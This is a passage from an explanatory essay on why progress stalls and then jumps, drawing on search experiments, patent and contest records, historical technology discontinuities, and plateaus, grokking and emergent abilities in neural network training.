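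Benincasa (2020), in *Evolutionary Behavioral Economics*, repeated the experiment with 72 students at the University of Trento. They designed pictures by switching ten symbols on or off and sold them to an imaginary space traveller, whose hidden tastes followed an NK landscape. Each student faced a smooth landscape (*K* = 0) and a rugged one (*K* = 5) with 32 peaks. Half the students had 10 trials on each landscape, and the others had 20. The starting picture was always the worst of the 1,024 possible pictures.

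| Result | Smooth | Rugged |
|---|---|---|
| Share who found the best design | 56.9% | 0% |
| Average best score so far, 10 trials | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Average best score so far, 20 trials | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Average number of symbols changed, 10 trials | 2.86 | 2.83 |
| Average number of symbols changed, 20 trials | 2.42 | 2.34 |

The last two rows compare each new picture with the student's best so far and leave out trials that repeated that best picture. About 45% of these new pictures changed a single symbol, and about 3% changed nine or ten. Students began with large changes and then made smaller ones, as Kauffman and colleagues would recommend. On the rugged landscape, students with 20 trials made larger changes again towards the end.

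Freedom to make large changes did not always help. On the smooth landscape, every symbol in the starting picture was in its worse state. Anyone who changed the symbols one by one and kept each improvement would have reached the best design in exactly 10 trials, but more than two-fifths of the students did not find it. They didn't know that the landscape was smooth, and they did worse because they explored as if it might be rugged.

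In the simulations with inversions, the chance of escape stays the same however long a plateau lasts. But if researchers search further after failure, as these participants did, a long plateau may make escape more likely. This effect can't be strong everywhere, because Yin and Wang found that tasks that had gone longer without a record tended to need more attempts from then on. Hard tasks also have longer plateaus, though, which could hide a modest benefit.

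These experiments probably understate how much knowledge can help search. The contributions in an NK landscape are random numbers, so participants have little to learn beyond which parts interact. *Searching far away from the lamp-post* (Vuculescu, 2017) used a rugged task with a pattern that people could detect. As participants gathered information, they began to make moves based on a model of the problem, as well as local changes and random distant ones.

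Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and Amidi, in *Cognitive microfoundations of search*, gave a task of this kind to 375 people across three studies. Those with stronger cognitive abilities made more local changes and fewer random distant ones, so in this respect their search was more like a textbook adaptive walk.

### Evidence from patents

In a 2001 study of US patents, Fleming and Sorenson looked for the same effects in real inventions. They treated the technical categories listed on each patent as the invention's parts, and judged parts to be highly interdependent if earlier inventors had seldom combined them with a variety of others. Later patents most often cited inventions with intermediate interdependence. This resembles the NK result that a little interaction improves the best possible designs, while a great deal makes them hard to find.

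Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, argue that science leads inventors more directly to useful combinations, rules out fruitless paths, and encourages them to carry on after failures. They used references to scientific papers as a sign that inventors had drawn on science, and found that science helped most when an invention's parts were highly interdependent. When the parts are nearly independent, trial and error works well without a theory. In landscape terms, science raises the share of proposals that succeed, especially where blind search is slowest.

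The quality of the science seems to matter too. In *Science quality and the value of inventions*, Poege and colleagues (2019) ranked patents by the quality of the scientific work they cited. Patents linked to the best science were twice as valuable as patents linked to low-ranked science, and the latter were worth about as much as patents with no direct link to science.

The patent studies don't give the ratio *r*/*q*, because patents record ideas somebody thought worth protecting and leave out most failures. Better funding may also lead teams both to read better science and to make more valuable products. The studies support the view that invention is not blind, but they don't measure how much this shortens its plateaus.

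### Where foresight runs out

Engineers learn mostly from designs that someone has tried, and what they learn becomes less useful as new designs differ more from those. On the landscape with 100 parts and *K* = 9, the correlation between a new design's score and the current design's score is 0.58 after five parts are changed, 0.33 after 10 and 0.10 after 20. Someone who knew the current design perfectly would have almost no basis for predicting how a design that differs in 20 parts would perform. At that distance, the ratio *r*/*q* falls towards 1 unless a theory also covers the new designs.

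A deliberate search can therefore stall much as a blind one does. Once researchers have tried the promising changes they can foresee, they can do little better than guess at the remaining improvements. Campbell's theory is most convincing here. The stall comes later and at a higher level than in a blind search, but researchers must then either develop a better theory or make bold attempts that will mostly fail.

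Expertise may even discourage bold attempts. Bergenholtz and colleagues describe a project in which members of the public and physicists tried to cool atoms by remote control. The members of the public explored far more widely than the experts' algorithms, which relied on a theory of how cold atoms behave. Fleming and Sorenson argue that science encourages inventors to continue on a promising path despite repeated failures. If the theory is wrong, that encouragement also keeps them on a plateau.

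## Records of past technologies and research contests

Benincasa's students had at most 20 trials each, on problems built from random numbers. Scientists and engineers leave much longer records of work on problems they at least partly understand. These records show how unevenly deliberate work proceeds and whether a long stall helps forecast the next advance.

### Nearly seven million attempts

Yin and Wang assembled histories from nine fields in which every attempt has a numerical score. Their data, unlike most histories of technology, include attempts that set no record, which lets them measure the length of a plateau in attempts.

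| Field | Tasks | Attempts | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 |
| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 | 27 |
| Biomedical computing contests | 70 | 15,529 | 222 |
| Data science contests (Kaggle) | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 |
| Data science contests (TopCoder) | 414 | 188,807 | 456 |
| Programming contests (MATLAB) | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 |
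| Formula 1 racing | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 |
| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 | 25 |

Kaggle supplies 85% of the attempts. The AI benchmarks have only about 27 results each, so they provide little evidence about very long plateaus in AI.

In all nine fields, most waits between records are short and a few are very long. The frequency of a wait of *w* attempts falls roughly as 1/*w*ᵞ, with γ between 2 and 3. At γ = 2, waits of at least 100 attempts are ten times as common as waits of at least 1,000. If every attempt had a fixed 1% chance of success, they would be more than 8,000 times as common.

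Independent draws from a fixed distribution also produce very long waits, but they produce too few records. Yin and Wang find that the number of records in *n* attempts grows faster than ln *n*, the rate for independent draws, but more slowly than *n*, the rate if every attempt had the same chance of beating the frontier.

The third regularity is that long stalls tend to be followed by long further waits, so quick successes also tend to come together. This gives early luck lasting effects. If records came independently, the variance in their number could not exceed the average, so among tasks that average 100 records, most would have between 80 and 120. Yin and Wang find that the spread instead grows roughly in proportion to the average, so two contests of the same kind can end with very different totals.

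### Resets and refinements

Yin and Wang explain these patterns with a model in which a design has very many parts. Each part has a score between 0 and 1, and the design's score is a weighted sum of its parts' scores. Each attempt is either a radical reset, which draws new random scores for every part, or an incremental refinement, which copies the leading design and redraws the score of one part. Successive refinements redraw the same part's score until it improves, then move on to the next part.

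The number of records depends on how long each part goes without improvement. If the current part scores *x*, a new draw beats it with probability 1 − *x*, so *w* draws in a row all fail with probability *x*ʷ. Since *x* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average of *x*ʷ is 1/(*w* + 1). Half of all parts are therefore still unbeaten after one draw, a third after two, and one in 101 after a hundred.

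The average wait is the sum of these probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. But no wait within a history of *n* attempts can be longer than *n*, so the average is roughly the sum of the first *n* terms, or about ln *n*. If each record takes about ln *n* attempts, then *n* attempts produce about *n*/ln *n* records. Radical resets add only about ln *n* more, because each has to beat all the resets before it.

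| Attempts | Records from independent draws (ln *n*) | Records in the model (*n*/ln *n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 145 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 72,400 |

In the model, the chance that the next attempt sets a record falls only from about 12% to 7% between a thousand and a million attempts, while for independent draws it falls a thousandfold. Yin and Wang emphasise that the form of the law doesn't depend on the mix of resets and refinements. The number of records does depend on the mix, and would be about half as large if only half the attempts were refinements.

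The model also explains why the wait for the next record tends to be longer after a long stall. After *Q* failed refinements of a part, the next one succeeds with probability 1/(*Q* + 2), which is one in ten after 8 failures and one in a hundred after 98. The probability falls because the failures are evidence that the part was already good, not because the part has become harder to improve. Once a refinement succeeds, the search turns to a part that nobody has worked on and the chance of success returns to one in two, so the first record after a stall often starts a burst of further records.

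With both kinds of attempt, the frontier has a probability of about 1/(1 + *w*/*n*) × 1/(1 + *w*/*Q*) of standing for another *w* attempts, where *Q* is now the number of attempts since the last record. After 10,000 attempts, a frontier that has stood for 100 attempts has an 8% chance of standing for another 1,000, and one that has stood for 1,000 has a 45% chance. With independent draws, the chance would be 91% in both cases.

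This model has no local peaks because its parts contribute independently, as in an NK landscape with *K* = 0. The researchers in it don't know in advance which new versions will be better. It still reproduces the plateaus and bursts seen in nine fields of deliberate work. Plateaus and bursts are therefore poor evidence that a landscape is rugged, and they can't be used to infer how much the searchers knew.

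The *n*/ln *n* law requires an endless supply of parts that nobody has improved. With a fixed number of parts, the search would have to return to parts it had already improved, and the number of records would eventually grow only logarithmically. Yin and Wang also assume that fresh designs differ by more than the total gain from refinements, so a reset can still overtake a heavily refined leader.

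### When everyone can see the leading design

*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) describes the MATLAB contests, which offer a way to check the model. The software company MathWorks set a problem too hard to solve exactly, and about 120 people competed over a week to write the best program for it. Anyone could copy the leading entry and modify it, and the prize was something like a T-shirt.

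The average contest had about 2,150 entries during the period when everyone could see the code, and about 126 of them took the lead. Independent draws would have produced about 8 leaders. The *n*/ln *n* law predicts 280, or roughly 200 after allowing for the share of entries that weren't refinements, which is too many but much closer to 126 than the figure for independent draws.

The contests fit the model's assumption about resets less well. Miu and colleagues report that after the first day or two, a new approach rarely took the lead, because many people had already improved the leading program.

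The contests can also be used to test the effect of openness. In the early contests everyone could see all the code from the start, but from 2004 the organisers hid it for the first two days. Yin and Wang found that open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed phases over the same interval. Their model predicts more records in open phases because people who can see the leading design can refine it, while those who cannot must refine a worse one or try a leap.

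Hidden code may not account for the whole difference, because entrants in the later contests also had very little feedback. Miu and colleagues explain that entrants did not learn even their own scores on the first day, and learned only their rank on the second.

In data science contests where entrants kept their solutions private, Yin and Wang compared the current record holder with everyone else. Record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while the rate for the others fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. Access to the best design can explain this gap, but record holders may also be more skilled.

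Yin and Wang expect a similar gap in AI, where some developers publish their models and others keep them private, but they don't test this prediction. If they are right, publishing a leading model would shorten the plateaus that follow, because more people could refine the model.

### How large the records are

Yin and Wang's three regularities concern only when records occur and how many there are, so they can't show whether long plateaus end in large jumps.

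Miu and colleagues measured how much each new leading entry improved the score. They called an entry a tweak if its code closely resembled the previous leader's and a leap if it differed greatly. Among entries that took the lead, tweaks outnumbered leaps 16 to 1, but the average leap improved the score about 11 times as much as the average tweak. Tweaks therefore supplied a little over half of the total improvement. Gains also varied enormously within each group, so a few of these entries must have contributed much of the progress.

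Among all entries, tweaks outnumbered leaps by only two or three to one, so a tweak was five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. On these rough averages, leaps still brought more progress per attempt, because a successful leap improved on the previous leader by so much more. A leap presumably also took longer to write. Successful leaps often reused existing code, drawing on about three recent entries, compared with two for successful tweaks.

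Miu and colleagues saw long flat stretches and large jumps in the contests, and they compare the pattern with punctuated equilibrium. But they doubt that the periods between jumps count as stasis, because tweaks achieved so much during those periods.

### Electronic components, year by year

M'Hamdi and Jeong used 1.74 million product listings from two distributors of electronic components to measure the date and size of advances. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they found the cutoff for the best 1% of each year's products and defined the frontier as the best cutoff so far. They counted an advance as substantial if the frontier rose by more than about 26% between one year with enough data and the next.

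A detailed study of 29 capabilities found 63 episodes of substantial advance, of which 49 lasted a single year. The proportion was similar when the threshold for a substantial advance was set at values from 12% to 100%. In 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year supplied on average 79.3% of the three-year gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Under steady growth, it would have supplied a third.

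Random timing alone could produce figures like these. In M'Hamdi and Jeong's wider sample of 204 capabilities, a substantial advance occurred in about 11% of the years they tested. If every year had that same chance, regardless of earlier years, 89% of episodes would last one year. If the advances were also equal in size, with no progress between them, the first year would supply about 89% of the gain in an average window. The 29 capabilities may have advanced more often than the rest, which would lower both baselines, but the observed 78% and 79% are not clearly higher than chance would produce.

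The method is also biased towards finding concentrated gains. Every window must begin with an advance, so its first year will contribute a lot. A capability that improved by a steady 20% a year would never cross the 26% threshold and would not appear in either statistic. M'Hamdi and Jeong chose the 29 capabilities by hand. These include memory clocks, which improved fairly gradually, and one type of voltage regulator, whose frontier stayed almost flat.

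Annual data can't distinguish a sudden leap from twelve months of steady improvement. Years with fewer than 40 usable listings are left out, so several years of progress can look like one. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they would need to compare their results with models of smooth progress and of rare events before attributing the pattern to punctuated equilibrium.

They compared two models for forecasting advances. The first used four facts about the frontier's own history, including how fast it had recently moved and how long ago it last advanced. The second added twenty indicators, such as how many manufacturers were competing near the top, whether related capabilities had just advanced, and how quickly the runner-up was catching up. They fitted each model only to earlier years, then used it to predict the next year.

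The extra indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 years. M'Hamdi and Jeong scored each model by how often it ranked a year with an advance above a year without one, where guessing scores 0.5. The model with the extra indicators scored 0.042 lower on average. It was also overconfident. In 40 cases where its forecasts averaged 35%, an advance followed only 10% of the time, about the same as the overall rate.

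Missing data and small numbers caused some of the poor results. One of the worst years had only four advances, but the average stayed negative even without the two worst years. The catalogues also lack prices and sales figures, which might have shown where demand was growing, so other data might still give some warning.

### Jumps measured in years of progress

A 30% gain may be routine in one technology and astonishing in another. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, therefore compares each advance with the earlier trend. It defines a discontinuity as progress far beyond what that trend predicted, measured in years:

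discontinuity = (new value − old value) / earlier yearly progress − years elapsed

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures discontinuities in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new development raises it to 800 today, the gain of 200 equals 100 years of earlier progress. The gain took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least 10 years "moderate" and one of at least 100 years "large". It calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departed from an established trend.

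AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* points out that, under this definition, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress at once is not a discontinuity, because the jump only returns the measure to its old trend. A jump after a plateau counts only if it takes the measure far above that trend, though the two cases can look alike on a graph.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more in 20 of them. Twelve trends had a large, robust discontinuity. Ten events caused these discontinuities and are listed below with the group's estimates.

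| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
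| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new copper-oxide superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

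Such events mattered, but most progress came in other ways. On average, large robust discontinuities contributed 14% of the total progress in a trend.

### Where the ten jumps came from

Some of these jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of a record-breaking ocean liner in 1909. If the aeroplane had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes needed a range of about 1,600 miles before they could compete with ships. By the time they had it, sixteen years of improvement had also made them about four times as fast, and all of that improvement entered the transatlantic speed record at once.

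Missiles followed a similar course. An unpowered missile has to travel at several thousand miles an hour to cross an ocean, so the first to cross one was certain to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace argues that anyone watching the trends in rockets and aeroplanes could have predicted this jump.

Other records depended on what someone was willing to pay for. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. As far as Grace can tell, this was mostly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought such a ship would be a good idea. It ran at a loss, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but it carried a small payload and was only accurate enough to hit a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone wanted one.

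Superconductivity is the closest example of a long search that led to a sudden advance. From 1957, physicists understood the leading theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found it near that temperature in a ceramic, a surprising kind of material, and the next year a related compound superconducted above 90 kelvin. The theory had probably helped discourage people from trying better materials, as can happen when experts search only where they expect success.

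Nuclear weapons, too, relied on a recently discovered phenomenon, but they also required a physical threshold (the critical mass) and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Grace's ten cases therefore have several different causes, and few resemble an escape from a local peak.

### Which cases and which measures

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so the share of its trends that contain them is a poor guide to technology in general. It collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty, and favoured cases that seemed likely to contain discontinuities and had usable data. The group found a large robust discontinuity in 32% of trends, and it therefore treats that figure as, at best, an upper bound on how common they are.

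Nuño Sempere tried to reduce this bias in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and judged, mostly from their Wikipedia articles, that 12 had a big discontinuity. He guessed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. A member of AI Impacts replied that the group had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausibly having big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all of them large and robust. This roughly fits his guess, but eight cases are very few.

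The results also depend on the choice of measure and the assumed trend. The first transatlantic telegraph, which took 16 hours to send 98 words, was a jump of 2,085 years for a 140-character message, but Grace estimates that a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The Great Eastern's jump falls from 400 years to between 11 and 13 if ship sizes were following an accelerating curve rather than an exponential one.

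Product features, such as the size of a ship or the height of a tower, produced most of the jumps. An extreme value is easier to achieve when it doesn't have to be useful. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities of at least ten years, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends tracked how well a product did its main job, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. They had two discontinuities in total, both shorter than a century.

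One commenter on Sempere's post objects to the whole exercise, arguing that with enough archives and hindsight, someone can find a smooth curve behind almost anything, including the Industrial Revolution. The commenter adds that a few specialists being able to watch a number rise hardly matters if everyone else was taken by surprise. This is a good objection to using smooth measures as reassurance. Sempere answers that he didn't look for smooth curves, and that he counted radar and powered flight as discontinuities even though both went through many intermediate versions.

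Another commenter points out that the choice of measure can also create jumps, because someone who picks among many abilities after the fact is likely to find one that jumped. For example, the language model GPT-3 might continue the trend in predicting text and still be a leap in writing code. A forecast of a discontinuity therefore means little unless it names the measure in advance.

The method also works poorly for entirely new abilities. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of the number of scooters of a particular brand, which had to go from zero to one on the first day of production. Since there had been no earlier progress, that step counted as infinitely many years of progress. The same would be true of the first AI system to do something no machine had done before.

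### AlexNet and computer chess

Two of the areas AI Impacts investigated concern AI, and neither had a ten-year jump. In the ImageNet contest, where programs label photographs, every team mislabelled at least 25% of the images in 2010 and 2011. AlexNet cut the error rate to 16.4% in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this was equal to three years of progress when measured by the error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal. AlexNet was only a few years early by these measures, although Baciak and colleagues treat it as the start of an era.

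However, the contest had run only twice before, and two data points can't establish a trend. If the first two years were unusually slow or fast, the estimate would be badly off. The estimate also doesn't measure how much faster the field progressed afterwards.

Chess has a longer record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used ratings from a Swedish association that plays programs against one another on standard hardware. Between 1984 and 2018 the best program's rating rose regularly, except for a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the usual rate. Part of that jump came from faster computers, which the association introduced at the same time as a strong new program. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, during decades of fairly regular improvement in chess programs.

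A ten-year jump is also much harder to achieve in a fast-moving field. A result about 10% above the trend is ten years early if the measure grows by 1% a year, but it has to be 1,024 times the predicted value if the measure doubles every year. A commenter on Sempere's post estimated that a secret project ten thousand times as expensive as the AI projects of the time would have put the field slightly less than four years ahead of its trend in computing power. So an advance could change the world and still be too small to count as a discontinuity.

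### Is a jump ever due?

None of these studies supports the idea that a long plateau makes the next advance more likely. In Yin and Wang's model, a frontier that has stood for a small part of its history has about a 50% chance of lasting as long again and a 25% chance of lasting three times as long again. Even if this pattern arises only because some tasks are harder than others, a forecaster who can't tell how hard a task is should expect a longer wait after a longer plateau.

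The components data point weakly in the same direction. M'Hamdi and Jeong found that the odds of an advance fell by about 9% with each year since the last one. But when they allowed for slow changes in the overall rate of advances, the decline was no larger than chance could explain. They found no sign that the odds rose as the time since the last advance grew.

AI Impacts did not test whether plateaus precede jumps, but its longest history includes a jump after a very long plateau. Pyramids reached 146.5 metres within about a century of Djoser's. According to Grace, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. Someone who predicted after the first thousand years that a taller building would come soon would have been wrong for almost three thousand more.

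An advance that has already happened may be a better guide to further progress. Yin and Wang found that records tend to come in bursts. Grace noticed that 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those cases the change coincided with a discontinuity, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The components offer less support, since the size of an initial gain had no clear relationship with the share of progress that followed over the next two years.

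When a field has stalled, forecasters therefore have more reason to expect rapid progress, at least per attempt, after the first new record than before it.

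## Sudden changes inside the training of neural networks

Researchers can save copies of a neural network throughout training and later check what was changing inside it during a plateau, whereas historians of ships or superconductors have no comparable record.

A network's behaviour depends on numerical weights, of which a large language model has billions. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts its training examples. For a language model, the examples are texts and the task is to predict the next token (a word or part of one). The standard method, gradient descent, calculates how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

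new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

An adaptive walk tests one change at a time, whereas gradient descent calculates the slopes for all the weights together and changes all the weights at once. But the slopes contain no information about distant designs.

### Why training stalls

Gradient descent slows down where the slopes are close to zero. This happens near local minima, where the loss rises in every direction, and near saddles, where it still falls in some directions. A local minimum is the counterpart of a local peak, because lower loss is better. If each of 100 directions were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the rest, only about one flat point in 10³⁰ would be a local minimum. Bakhtin and colleagues make a similar argument about genomes.

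Real curvatures are not independent, but Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that saddle points are a greater obstacle than local minima in large networks. The plateaus around them can slow training so much that it seems to have reached a local minimum. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) supports this with a simpler learning model whose saddle points researchers can count exactly.

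A network with four weights can produce plateaus. Suppose it is trained to make *ab* equal 1 and *cd* equal 0.5, with the loss ½(1 − *ab*)² + ½(0.5 − *cd*)². The slope of the loss with respect to *a* is −*b*(1 − *ab*), which is almost zero as long as *b* is. Changing either weight in a pair therefore has little effect until the other has grown. The table shows what happens if all four weights start at 0.0001. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, for very small steps.

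| Time | *ab* | *cd* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.623 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.307 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.124 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.119 |
| 17 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.057 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.001 |

The loss falls in two stages, with a plateau before each. By time 6 it has dropped by only 0.3%, but *ab* has grown about 160,000-fold from its tiny starting value. Starting with weights ten times smaller would lengthen the first plateau by 2.3 units of time and leave the drop that follows just as steep.

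*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that a larger class of simple networks behaves this way. Training moves from saddle to saddle, and near each one the network's output appears constant while the next feature grows. The time spent near a saddle depends on the logarithm of that feature's initial size, while the move to the next saddle takes a roughly fixed time.

In practice, training estimates the slopes from random samples of the data, which adds noise. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) find that the noise doesn't alter the basic pattern. The noise affecting a feature peaks before the network has fully learned that feature, so the noise could serve as a sign of progress.

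Proofs that training proceeds in such stages cover only linear networks and some shallow nonlinear ones. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the general case for deep networks as an open problem. Experiments have still found several plateaus in a row in deep networks, according to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025).

### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme delay between a network fitting its training data and learning the rule behind it. The team trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic that wraps round at 97 as a clock does at 12. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol. It answered the training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of having learned the rule until about step 100,000, and took close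 to a million steps to answer the other half of the table correctly. The paper calls this late generalisation grokking.

The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. In a similar task, when the network saw between 25% and 30% of the table, each percentage point removed lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. Removing five points would therefore make the delay five to eight times as long.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what was happening during such a delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113 and examined the finished network. It had learned to place the numbers around circles and add them by rotation. Turning through the angles for two numbers in succession gives the angle for their sum, and a full turn returns to the starting point, just as sums modulo 113 return to 0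 on reaching 113.

They then tested earlier copies of the network, measuring how well each did with only these rotations and how badly it did without them. In the table below, an epoch is one pass through the training questions.

| Epochs | Loss on new questions | What was happening inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | The network memorised the training answers |
| 1,400–9,400 | High | The rotation method gradually formed |
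| 9,400–14,000 | Dropped suddenly | The network shed the memorised answers |

The hidden measures changed throughout 8,000 epochs in which the visible loss was flat. Weight decay caused the last phase. This common technique shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and so favours methods that need smaller weights. The networks did not grok without it or a similar technique.

These measures would not have given a warning, however, because Nanda and colleagues could define them only after studying the finished network. They also had no way to predict when the drop would come. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers still typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and apply them in retrospect.

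Later experiments showed that grokking depends on the training conditions. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on image, language and molecule data, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it even in linear regression. When Nanda and colleagues' networks had enough data, the gap between memorising and generalising disappeared, although the loss still fell sharply.

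### Learning to copy a pattern

Language models also go through a sudden change early in training. Transformers contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. An induction head finds the previous appearance of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that labels each token with the one before it.

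*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 34 transformers at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how well it learns from what it has just read. This advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed the same. An advantage of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed while the advantage was rising.

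The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley", so the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

In small models, the evidence that induction heads caused the improvement is strong. Disabling them removed most of the advantage, and a design that let them form more easily made the jump happen earlier. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 saved copies of each model.

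Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified transformer, the wait before induction heads emerge grows with the square of the length of the text, so doubling the length makes the wait about four times as long.

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers to add neighbouring numbers modulo 17. For example, 3, 9, 12 becomes 3, 12, 4. During the plateau, the network copied the first number correctly but then tended to repeat itself. Its attention was already shifting towards the right positions between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. Strengthening attention to those positions shortened the plateau, and weakening it made the plateau longer. The plateau disappeared when the network started with attention weights from a fully trained network,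 but not when it started with other parts of a trained network.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar bottleneck in language models. They used Pythia, an open series of language models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes. On a task that required repeating a sequence, the ability appeared abruptly but at different times in different runs. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, and some small ones never did. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the model saved just after the jump into the one saved just before, the earlier model showed most of the new ability. The saved models were 1,000 steps apart, so a jump may have taken hundreds of steps.

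### Jumps between model sizes

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) compared finished models of different sizes instead of following one model through training. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't. For example, only OpenAI's GPT-3 models with at least 13 billion weights scored much above zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems.

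Another of their examples is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the design or the training objective was at fault. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with 540 billion weights and no such redesign, so the earlier failure had been a matter of size.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates most of these jumps. If an answer has ten steps, each independently correct with probability *p*, the whole answer is correct with probability *p*¹⁰.

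| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

The average number of correct steps rises smoothly, while the all-or-nothing score rises sharply. A small test sharpens the contrast, because a model with a 0.6% success rate will more likely than not score zero on 100 questions.

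Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, came from two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One required the output to match the answer exactly, and the other gave credit only if the correct option was the model's first choice. When they gave partial credit instead, GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size. Using more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

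The way models are scored doesn't explain every sudden jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that models' performance on two sets of exam questions began to improve only once the training loss fell below a threshold, even when the score was the probability of the correct answer. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at all with fewer than a certain number of layers.

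Partial credit may also measure the wrong thing. A program with one faulty step in ten may be useless, so its user cares about the rise from 11% to 60%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that people may choose smooth measures only with hindsight, and that these measures may not predict the score that matters. A commenter on Sempere's post also warned about hindsight.

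### The luck of the training run

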